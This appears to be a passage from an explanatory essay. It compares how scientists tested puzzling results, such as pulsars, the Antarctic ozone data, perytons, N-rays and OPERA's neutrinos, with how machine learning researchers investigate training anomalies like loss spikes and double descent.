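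The group considered whether the pulses came from another civilisation. If the transmitter were on a planet, the planet's orbit around its star would alter the timing of the pulses. Hewish's measurements showed only the changes caused by the Earth's own motion. Just before Christmas, Bell found a similar signal in a different part of the sky, with pulses 1.2 seconds apart, so any special explanation, such as a single transmitter, now had to account for two sources.

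The group submitted its paper about half a year after Bell first noticed the scruff. Bell dates the submission to the end of January, and Hewish dates it to 8 February. The explanation followed later in 1968, when Thomas Gold proposed that the pulses came from spinning neutron stars and predicted that the stars would slow down. Observations of a pulsar in the Crab Nebula soon confirmed the prediction.

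### Whether NASA's software threw away the ozone hole

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Halley station had fallen sharply. NASA satellites had been measuring ozone over all of Antarctica since the 1970s. The Lawrence Hall of Science teaching text *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* repeats the popular story that NASA missed the ozone hole because its software was set to discard very low values.

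The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim tried to trace the story that NASA's software had discarded low ozone readings over Antarctica, and found that people knew it but could not give a source. He then asked NASA. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) prints the reply from Richard McPeters, head of NASA's ozone processing team, who called the story a myth that had begun with a colleague's mistaken answer on television. The software flagged values below 180 Dobson units (equivalent to a 1.8 mm layer of pure ozone) as doubtful but kept them. The number of flags rose suddenly in the data for October 1983, and the team noticed when it processed those data in mid-1984.

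The team first suspected the satellite, which was well past its design life. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, recall that they quickly ruled this out and looked for a ground measurement. The only one available was from the South Pole station, normally a trusted source, which showed about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. The station's readings were wrong because its operators had used the wrong wavelengths, but its scientists did not retract them until 1986. New South Pole readings from October 1984 agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted a summary of its findings for a conference the following August.

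The participants disagree about how closely NASA was watching the data. In an interview quoted in a reader's comment on Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know?* (2017), Farman said that the software had flagged about 70 per cent of the October data and that nobody was looking. But he also said that NASA knew of the problem by about January 1985. The conference summary is better evidence, since its title already mentions unusually low ozone in October of both 1983 and 1984. Schmidt concludes that poor communication caused most of the delay. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites confirmed the low values, but the letter went to a centre that worked on balloons and rockets.

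The British group also had doubts. In the National Library of Scotland's *Back to the future*, Shanklin recalls that his boss first thought the low values might be a one-off. In Norton's interview *Jon Shanklin* (1999), he said that the old ozone instrument and a new one ran side by side at Halley for two weeks and agreed, which made a worn-out instrument an unlikely cause. Farman also pointed to weather records that showed no change in winds or temperatures, so a shift in air movement was not a good explanation either.

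The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi had reported low ozone at another Antarctic station in 1984. According to a second reader's comment on Schmidt's article, people at the conference told him to check his calibration. NASA published its satellite results in 1986, and flights over Antarctica in 1987 provided the decisive evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone.

### Microwave ovens and fast radio bursts

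In 2007 Duncan Lorimer and colleagues reported a radio burst a few milliseconds long in old recordings from the Parkes telescope in Australia. It swept down through the frequencies as a distant pulsar's pulses do, but much more slowly. The delay between two frequencies, in milliseconds, is:

delay ≈ 4.15 × DM × (1/ν_low² − 1/ν_high²)

The frequencies ν are in gigahertz, and DM, the *dispersion measure*, is a count of the electrons along the path. The burst had a DM of about 375, so its signal at 1.3 gigahertz arrived about 230 milliseconds after its signal at 1.5. The Milky Way has too few electrons in that direction to cause such a delay, which suggested a source in a distant galaxy.

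Four years later, Sarah Burke-Spolaor and colleagues described 16 similar signals from Parkes, which they called *perytons*. The telescope's receiver observes 13 patches of sky at once. A distant burst should be strong in one patch or a few neighbouring ones, but the perytons appeared in all 13, so they had to come from nearby. Many of them had nearly the same sweep as Lorimer's burst, so astronomers had good reason to wonder whether that burst was local too.

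Petroff and colleagues (2015) traced perytons to microwave ovens in *Identifying the Source of Perytons at the Parkes Radio Telescope*. In January 2015 a new interference monitor picked up signals near 2.4 gigahertz, the frequency microwave ovens use, at the same moments as three perytons. The researchers then produced perytons at will by opening an oven door while the oven was still running, with the telescope at a suitable angle. Perytons had also clustered in office hours, unlike the fast radio bursts.

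Researchers found the ovens about four years after the first report of perytons, but only a couple of months after the simultaneous signals. The finding removed a reason to doubt the bursts but did not prove that they were real. Better evidence came from other instruments. The Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico detected a burst in 2012 whose source later repeated, and in 2017 astronomers traced it to a small galaxy about three billion light years away. Signals with the same sweep had come from both ovens and distant galaxies, so treating them all as one effect would have been a mistake.

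### N-rays

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation that he called N-rays. He detected them by eye in a dark room, as a slight brightening of a spark or a faintly glowing screen. More than a hundred scientists, most of them in France, reported seeing effects of the rays, while several prominent physicists elsewhere saw nothing.

The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and described the visit in *The n-Rays*, a letter to Nature. Blondlot was using an aluminium prism to spread the rays into a spectrum, and an observer located its bright lines by moving a glowing thread. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, but the observer kept finding the lines in the same places. In another demonstration, a steel file held near the eyes was supposed to make a dim clock easier to see. Wood substituted a piece of wood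 of the same shape, and the result was the same.

Wood could make these tests without knowing whether N-rays existed. If the observer's reports did not depend on the prism, they could not be evidence of rays that the prism had bent. Wood's letter appeared about a year and a half after Blondlot's announcement, and belief in the rays then faded quickly outside France.

### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

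The OPERA experiment in Italy timed neutrinos that had travelled about 730 kilometres through the Earth from CERN, near Geneva. In September 2011, after months of internal checks, the team announced that the neutrinos had arrived about 61 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Light takes about 2.4 milliseconds to cover the distance, so the neutrinos seemed to be faster than light by one part in 40,000. The discrepancy was about six times the estimated error.

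Other physicists had strong reasons to doubt OPERA's result. In 1987, neutrinos from a star that exploded some 168,000 light years away reached Earth about three hours before its light, roughly as theory predicts. With OPERA's extra speed, they would have arrived four years early. This comparison was not conclusive, because those neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's.

OPERA's own critics pointed to the length of CERN's pulses, which was about ten microseconds. The team could not tell when in a pulse a particular neutrino had set out, so it had to match the arrival times to the pulses statistically. CERN then sent pulses only a few nanoseconds long, and the 20 neutrinos that OPERA detected were still about 62 nanoseconds early. The repeat ruled out pulse length as the cause, but it used the same clock, so it could not rule out a clock fault.

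A fibre-optic cable that carried the time signal from a GPS receiver to OPERA's clock was not fully plugged in, which delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds. The clock therefore ran late and recorded each neutrino as arriving too early. A second fault, in an oscillator, partly offset this error. Cosmic-ray particles that crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector showed when the delay had begun and ended. In March 2012 another experiment in the same laboratory, ICARUS, timed seven neutrinos and found that they travelled at the speed of light, within its margin of error. By June, nine months after the original announcement, OPERA had corrected its result, which now agreed with ICARUS's.

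### Franklin's strategies

In *The Neglect of Experiment* (1986) and later work, the philosopher Allan Franklin, who trained as a physicist, collected the arguments scientists use to show that a result is real. He took two of them, intervention and independent confirmation, from the philosopher Ian Hacking. The cases above contain examples of every argument in Franklin's collection and show how each can fail.

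| Strategy | Where it helped | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the instrument gives correct results on something known | Wilson and Penzias compared the antenna with liquid helium | OPERA's team had measured the delay in its cable, but the connection changed |
| Produce a known or suspected artifact on purpose | Rayleigh added hydrogen, and Petroff's group opened oven doors | It tests only artifacts that somebody has thought of |
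| Eliminate other explanations | The Cambridge group ruled out radar, satellites and a metal building | OPERA's team checked for months and missed the cable |
| Argue from the pattern of the results | The pulses kept sidereal time | The pulsar's apparent shifts in position suggested interference |
| Explain the result with a well-supported theory | Gold's neutron stars accounted for the pulses and their slowing | Theorists expected ozone to fall by only about 1 per cent a decade |
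| Use an instrument whose principle is well understood | Halley's instrument relied on ozone's known absorption of ultraviolet light | The same kind of instrument at the South Pole gave false readings when operators used the wrong wavelengths |
| Use statistics | Rayleigh's two groups of weights did not overlap | OPERA's result was six times its estimated error |
| Intervene and see whether the result changes | Wood removed the prism | Shorter pulses changed OPERA's beam but not its clock |
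| Confirm the result independently | A second telescope detected the pulsar | Many observers confirmed N-rays by the same unreliable method |

Franklin does not claim that any one strategy is sufficient, or that a scientist has to use them all. Judging by these cases, statistics alone is the weakest strategy, because a constant clock error makes every neutrino appear early by the same amount. Independent confirmation is stronger, but only if the second measurement doesn't share the suspected fault. OPERA's repeat with short pulses was new in most respects, but it still used the faulty part of the original experiment.

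### Collins's objection and Franklin's reply

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that such strategies cannot settle a real dispute by themselves. To find out whether an effect exists, scientists need a good detector. But they can tell whether a detector is good only by checking that it gives the right result, and the right result depends on whether the effect exists. Collins called this circle the *experimenters' regress*.

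Collins's main example was Joseph Weber, who reported from 1969 that large aluminium bars had detected gravitational waves. Other groups built similar bars and found nothing, but Weber could answer that their detectors were worse than his. The obvious way to compare the detectors was calibration, in which each group feeds pulses of known energy into its bar and counts how many it detects. Collins objected that calibration assumes a gravitational wave affects the bar in the same way as the artificial pulse, and a defender of Weber's result can reject that assumption. He thought that a social process among scientists ended the dispute, and that evidence alone did not determine the outcome.

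Franklin replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that Weber's critics had good reasons for rejecting his results, and that calibration was only one of them. In calibration tests, their method of analysis detected artificial pulses better than his did. When Weber said that real waves might have a different shape that suited his method, the critics analysed their data with his method too and still found nothing. They also found an error in one of his computer programs. Weber had also reported that his detector and another laboratory's responded at the same moments, but because of a time-zone mix-up, the recordings he compared were more than four hours apart. This last point can be judged without knowing whether gravitational waves exist, because a method that finds agreement between recordings made four hours apart will find it either way.

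The history of ozone supports Collins on one point, which is that scientists can judge an instrument by whether it gives the expected result. NASA's team trusted the South Pole instrument partly because its values looked normal, and Chubachi's colleagues doubted his because its values did not. Blondlot's defenders did much the same when they said that people who saw no N-rays had insensitive eyes. Expectations also help explain why Ohm's 3.3 K was treated as part of the margin of error in 1961 but made the front page of the New York Times in 1965, after a theory had given it a meaning.

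But the regress did not last in any of these cases. Wood's test would have worked whichever side was right, and so would the comparison between OPERA's clock and its neighbour's. New readings from the South Pole contradicted the old ones, although nobody there had a reason to hope to find a hole. Franklin's account therefore fits better with how the disputes ended, and Collins's with which instruments people suspected first and how long they took to suspect the others. A dispute could still get stuck if every available instrument relied on the same disputed assumption.

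### Where the comparison with machine learning holds

Several checks on neural networks follow the same logic. Running a training step on another machine is like observing the pulsar with another telescope. Liu and colleagues made the Slingshot spikes vanish by computing the loss more precisely, much as OPERA's team removed its anomaly by reconnecting the cable. Training with random rewards is like removing the prism, since most of the improvement that Shao and colleagues measured remained without correct feedback.

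Rayleigh advised magnifying a discrepancy, and machine learning researchers do something similar when they raise the learning rate in small models until spikes are frequent enough to study. Rayleigh had reason to think he was enlarging the same effect, because he increased only the share of nitrogen that came from ammonia. But a very high learning rate may produce a different kind of spike.

The most important difference in machine learning is that engineers can replay a stretch of training exactly. Astronomers could not replay Lorimer's burst, and Bell waited weeks for her source to return. Penzias and Wilson took a year to rule out possible faults, which engineers can do in hours by changing one thing at a time.

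An exact replay of a training run repeats every bug in the software, just as OPERA's short-pulse test repeated the timing error, so it does not independently confirm an anomaly. Two laboratories that train different models may still share the same optimizer, attention code and web text. Bell found a second pulsar that existed independently of her equipment and of the first pulsar. The nearest equivalent for a network is a model that another group has trained with different software on different data, and even that model may have the same basic design.

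The line between instrument and object is also less clear in machine learning. An antenna can add noise to a measurement of the background radiation, but it doesn't create the radiation. The optimizer Adam helps determine which network training produces. If an effect disappears when researchers replace Adam, they have learned that the effect depends on it, but they have also trained a different network. They still have to decide whether they were studying networks in general or networks trained with Adam.

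NASA could reprocess its satellite data because the software had flagged the low values without deleting them. Similarly, a machine learning team that keeps the logs and checkpoints of abandoned training branches can return to them when somebody has a better idea of what to look for.

### Why famous cases are a selected sample

These stories are a very unrepresentative sample of anomalies, so they can give the false impression that a persistent anomaly is usually a discovery. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each find an unexplained signal, and that ten of the signals are real phenomena and 990 are faults. If all ten discoveries become famous but only two of the faults do, discoveries will make up 83 per cent of the well-known stories (ten of 12) but only 1 per cent of the signals.

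The numbers are invented, but the records of the successful cases support the same conclusion. Bell had learned to recognise interference within the first few hundred feet of chart. After finding four pulsars, she searched several miles of recordings for more and found only a few faint candidates. Faults that are fixed quickly, such as a bad joint that an engineer tightens the next morning, don't become the subject of Nobel lectures. The famous faults are also unusual. N-rays and OPERA's neutrinos are well known because experienced scientists missed the faults before the results appeared in print, so these cases make faults look harder to find than most of them are.

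Missed discoveries are also hard to count, because an anomaly is still treated as error if nobody ever discovers its cause. Historians know about Cavendish's bubble, McKellar's 2.3 K and Ohm's excess only because somebody later discovered argon and the background radiation. As a student, Wilson himself had added 2.8 K to his measurements of the Milky Way to make them fit an earlier survey better, and he saw nothing remarkable in it until years later.

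## Choosing which anomalies to investigate further

Researchers can't follow up every anomaly, and even a real phenomenon may not be worth explaining. An engineer in the middle of a training run mostly wants to know how much computing time the anomaly could waste. A researcher choosing a project has to guess whether an explanation would be useful beyond the network where the anomaly appeared, and researchers disagree about how much to trust these guesses.

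### The case against narrow explanations

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) criticise much of the research on what they call edge cases, surprising effects that seldom appear in practical systems. Their examples are grokking, double descent and lottery tickets. In *double descent*, the error on unseen examples falls, rises and then falls again as a model gets larger. A *lottery ticket* is a small part of an untrained network that, trained alone, does as well as the whole network would.

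These effects attract a lot of attention. By June 2025, the three original papers had 7,272 citations, and 149 papers at NeurIPS 2024 mentioned at least one of the effects by name.

Lottery tickets, small parts of a network that can be trained on their own, seemed to offer a way to train with less compute. But the original method for finding one starts by training the full network, which uses the compute a team hoped to save. The team then removes the less important weights, resets the rest to their initial values and trains again. Jonathan Frankle, who first proposed the idea, said in 2023 that people should no longer treat lottery tickets as a research area, although the work still held lessons about how to do science.

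Double descent usually disappears under *regularisation*, any method that discourages a model from fitting its training examples too closely, such as weight decay or stopping early. It generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Grokking mostly occurs on small arithmetic tasks.

Jeffares and van der Schaar rounded a network's weights and counted the prime numbers among them to show how little a close fit can mean. Averaged over ten seeds, the count tracked performance on unseen examples in both grokking and double descent. The reason is trivial, since most weights start near 0, which isn't prime, and more of them round to primes as they grow. In the double descent experiment, larger networks also had more weights to count.

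Jeffares and van der Schaar call explanations of this kind narrow and ad hoc. They would prefer researchers to use odd effects to test broad theories, such as those about how model size affects error. They also point out that the complete list of any network's calculations is already a perfect narrow explanation, because it predicts everything the network does, but researchers learn nothing general from it.

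Some researchers advise asking at the start whether an effect occurs in practical systems and how artificial the conditions for producing it are. They also recommend cataloguing the settings in which it occurs, sharing code, comparing rival explanations, publishing negative results, and *preregistration*, which means writing down the hypothesis and planned analysis before running the experiment.

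Preregistering a prediction might not be enough to show that the prime-number theory is wrong, because the prime weights would probably grow in the next grokking network too. Researchers would have to predict the effect of an intervention, for example that encouraging prime weights makes a network learn sooner.

The criticism doesn't apply to loss spikes or massive activations, which occur in practical models. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that even a narrow explanation can be valuable when the effect causes problems.

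### Double descent before it had a name

Statistics textbooks teach that error on unseen examples should be lowest at an intermediate model size, because smaller models can miss patterns and larger ones can also fit the accidents of their training examples. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) extended the error curve past the size at which a model can fit every training example exactly. The error peaked at that size and then fell again, usually to below its earlier minimum.

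A small example shows why extra size can help. Suppose a model has one feature and one training example, in which the feature is 0.1 and the target is 1. The model fits the target exactly only if the feature's coefficient is 10. It then predicts 10 for a new example in which the feature is 1.

If the model has a second feature, which is 1 in the training example, many pairs of coefficients fit the target, and the smallest pair is about 0.10 and 0.99. For a new example in which both features are 1, the model then predicts about 1.09. At the peak, there is no choice among coefficients that fit the data, but beyond it the training method can select small ones, which usually give a smoother function.

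Belkin and colleagues trained models with different numbers of random features on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. With 10,000 features, the model could not classify new images at all, but with many more features it beat the best small model. They also trained neural networks on 4,000 images with ten possible labels, which gave 40,000 values to fit. The error peaked when the networks had about 40,000 weights, or roughly 50 neurons in their single hidden layer. Random forests, which average many decision trees, showed a similar curve.

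Belkin and colleagues suggested that earlier researchers may have overlooked double descent. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* by listing researchers who had noticed it. In 1989, Vallet and colleagues found the peak in error in artificial data by varying the number of examples instead of the size of the model. In 1990, Opper and colleagues proved that, in certain settings, performance improves away from the peak. In 2000, Duin published curves for real data that closely resemble Belkin's. Skurichina and Duin also improved a model at the peak by adding features that were pure noise.

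Belkin and colleagues give several reasons why the pattern was easy to miss. Classical statistics mostly used a small, fixed set of features. Researchers who used more flexible models nearly always regularised them, which flattens the peak, and the peak covers only a narrow range of model sizes. These reasons explain why few researchers saw the pattern, but not why others paid so little attention to those who did.

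Researchers probably didn't pursue the peak at first partly because the early results concerned one family of linear methods and some appeared in physics journals. The peak could also have looked like a defect that researchers already knew how to fix, since Vallet's group had shown that regularisation helped, and some related methods had no peak.

Belkin and colleagues showed the same curve in several kinds of model and named it. Many people were asking by then why huge networks that fit their training examples perfectly still do well on new ones, and Belkin and colleagues connected the curve to that question. Loog and colleagues agree that this went significantly beyond the earlier work.

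Double descent rarely affects people who train language models. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so it was probably far from fitting all its training text exactly. But a researcher who trusted the textbook curve would stop enlarging a model as soon as its error began to rise, and might miss a much better one. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite double descent as an edge case that corrected a broad theory.

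### Odd effects as raw material for theory

Simon and colleagues are more optimistic about studying regularities before anyone knows whether they will be useful. They point out that many physical laws, including Kepler's and Hooke's, began as patterns in measurements and were explained later.

One of their examples from neural networks began as an apparent curiosity. Take a network that multiplies its input by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂, and let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the product w₁w₂. If the learning rate is very small, w₁ changes at the rate −gw₂ and w₂ at the rate −gw₁. Then:

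rate of change of (w₁² − w₂²) = 2w₁(−gw₂) − 2w₂(−gw₁) = 0

The difference between the two squares therefore stays constant throughout training. Researchers first found this rule in linear networks, which nobody uses for practical tasks. They later traced it to a symmetry in which doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the network's output unchanged. Practical networks also have symmetries, for example in attention and before normalisation layers, so researchers could derive similar rules for them. In ordinary training, which uses larger steps and random batches, the conserved quantities drift predictably.

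Jeffares and van der Schaar would not object to this result, since the final explanation was broad. The disagreement is about how early a researcher can tell that an anomaly will lead to such an explanation. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that a researcher's guess about usefulness is noisy but better than random, and that it should guide the choice of project. Simon and colleagues advise newcomers to set benchmark scores aside and seek understanding for its own sake. They prefer to study behaviour that recurs across different architectures and datasets, because its cause must lie in something those systems share. They also warn that most quantities a researcher could measure follow no simple law.

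Softmax collapse shows how hard it is to judge in advance whether an anomaly will be useful to study. Prieto and colleagues found it in tiny networks learning modular addition, but correcting it also helps against late failures in language models, at least at unusually high learning rates. Runaway attention logits are a stronger argument for studying anomalies in artificial settings, because they were already a known problem in large models and researchers can now test remedies in small ones with less compute.

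### What a small reproduction is worth

A team that trains large models can estimate whether reproducing an anomaly at small scale would pay for itself. If C is the cost of the reproduction, the expected gain is:

net gain = p × q × L − C

p is the chance that the anomaly recurs in the next large run, q is the chance that the reproduction leads to a remedy that works there, and L is the computing time the team would otherwise lose. The numbers below are invented and assume a run that uses 10 million GPU-hours. With the middle values, the expected saving is 0.1 × 0.3 × 500,000, or 15,000 GPU-hours, and the net gain is 5,000. Each row changes one input and leaves the others at their middle values.

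| Input | Middle guess | Plausible range | Net gain across the range, in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reproduction, C | 10,000 | 3,000 to 30,000 | 12,000 to −15,000 |
| Chance of a remedy, q | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | −5,000 to 20,000 |
| Chance of recurrence, p | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.5 | −7,000 to 65,000 |
| Computing time lost, L | 500,000 | 5,000 to 5,000,000 | −9,850 to 140,000 |

Doubling p, q or L has the same effect on the expected saving, so the decision depends most on whichever the team knows least about. Here that is L, which ranges from roughly one restart to half the run. If the anomaly never sets the run back by more than a restart, the reproduction can't save more than it uses in this run, even if recurrence and a remedy are both certain. With the middle value of L, the reproduction breaks even when p is about 0.07. The team should therefore find out how bad the anomaly can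 get before putting much work into finding the cause.

The formula leaves out savings in later runs. If the team expects five similar runs, the expected saving rises to 75,000 GPU-hours. Other companies might also benefit, but a team has little reason to count their savings, so it will tend to investigate less than would be best for the field.

Spikes can also do damage beyond wasting computing time. After the spikes that Bai and colleagues call malignant, the training loss resumes its normal decline, but the loss on unseen text stops improving. The loss on unseen text falls rapidly after benign spikes. A monitor that tracks only the training loss could record both kinds as harmless.

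### Deadlines, conferences and missing results

Engineers with a deadline have good reason to work around an anomaly rather than investigate it. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on language models with up to about 300 billion weights, describes an automatic way to do this. When the loss spikes, the software skips that update and puts the same text back into later batches at random. If the spike persists, it lowers the learning rate. The report credits this method with steadier improvement on benchmarks. Recording which texts led to another spike when reused would also help to distinguish bad data from an unstable model, with almost no extra work.

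The K2 Team made a similar choice near the end of training *K2-V2*. Once the learning rate fell below 1 per cent of its peak, the overall size of the weights stopped changing. The team suspected that the updates had become too small for the number format, so it held the rate at 1 per cent instead of letting it fall to zero. This was a sensible way to finish the run but did not test the suspicion. The team also left for future investigation why the gradient norm rose until about the middle of training and then fell, when it normally rises towards the end.

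Academic researchers have different incentives. Simon and colleagues complain that conferences tend to reward technical complexity and undervalue simple insights. Conferences probably reward dramatic charts too. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that grokking often looks much less dramatic when researchers plot the loss instead of the accuracy.

A group that looks for such an effect in a practical model and finds nothing has little to publish. Other researchers can't tell whether two reports of the effect came from three attempts or from fifty, so they can't estimate p from the literature.

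### What public logs and spike checkpoints make possible

Complete training logs provide some of the missing base rates. The K2 Team released *K2-Horizon* with logs from 58 training runs. Rollbacks per 100,000 steps ranged from about 0.1 for the model with 3.7 billion weights to 13.8 in the first phase of the largest model's training. Because the rate varied more than a hundredfold within one family of models, an estimate of p from a single run could be badly wrong.

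Outside researchers can also use the logs to test ideas from small experiments. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) tests whether recent loss can give warning of a spike in small networks learning modular addition. It sets the warning thresholds on one set of runs and tests them on another. A rule based on how much the loss fluctuated from step to step gave advance warning of every spike, and a more elaborate statistic caught nearly all of them. The K2 Team found the gradient norm nearly useless for predicting spikes, so the simple rule would be worth trying on the large runs. A researcher could set the threshold on some of the K2-Horizon models, preregister it, and count the missed spikes and false alarms on the others.

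Researchers need checkpoints to see what was happening inside the network, because logs don't show it. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes two severe loss spikes in a model with 65 billion weights. After each spike, the team let training continue for a few steps, then went back to an earlier checkpoint and resumed the run from there. It published the checkpoints from the spikes and the exact order of the training text.

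The team noticed that short spikes usually came with large gradients, and suggested that the cap on the gradient norm kept these spikes from doing much harm. In spikes that lasted more than 100 steps, some of the gradients were below the cap, and these spikes damaged the model. Other researchers can look for what changed in the damaged model, for example by measuring its attention logits or recomputing a step at higher precision. They could also record each layer's gradient separately. In one small model described in *SPAM*, the gradients of several layers spiked one or two steps before the loss did.

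The ordinary checkpoints are less convenient because they are far apart. The team had uploaded 120 of the 360 from the main stage of training, or about one every 2,800 steps, so a researcher might have to replay thousands of steps to reach a spike, and it might not recur. Each checkpoint takes up more than 100 gigabytes, and the original run used 480 GPUs. But replaying 100 steps takes only about 0.03 per cent of the main stage's computation, so a university group with a modest cluster could study a spike in a model it could never afford to train.
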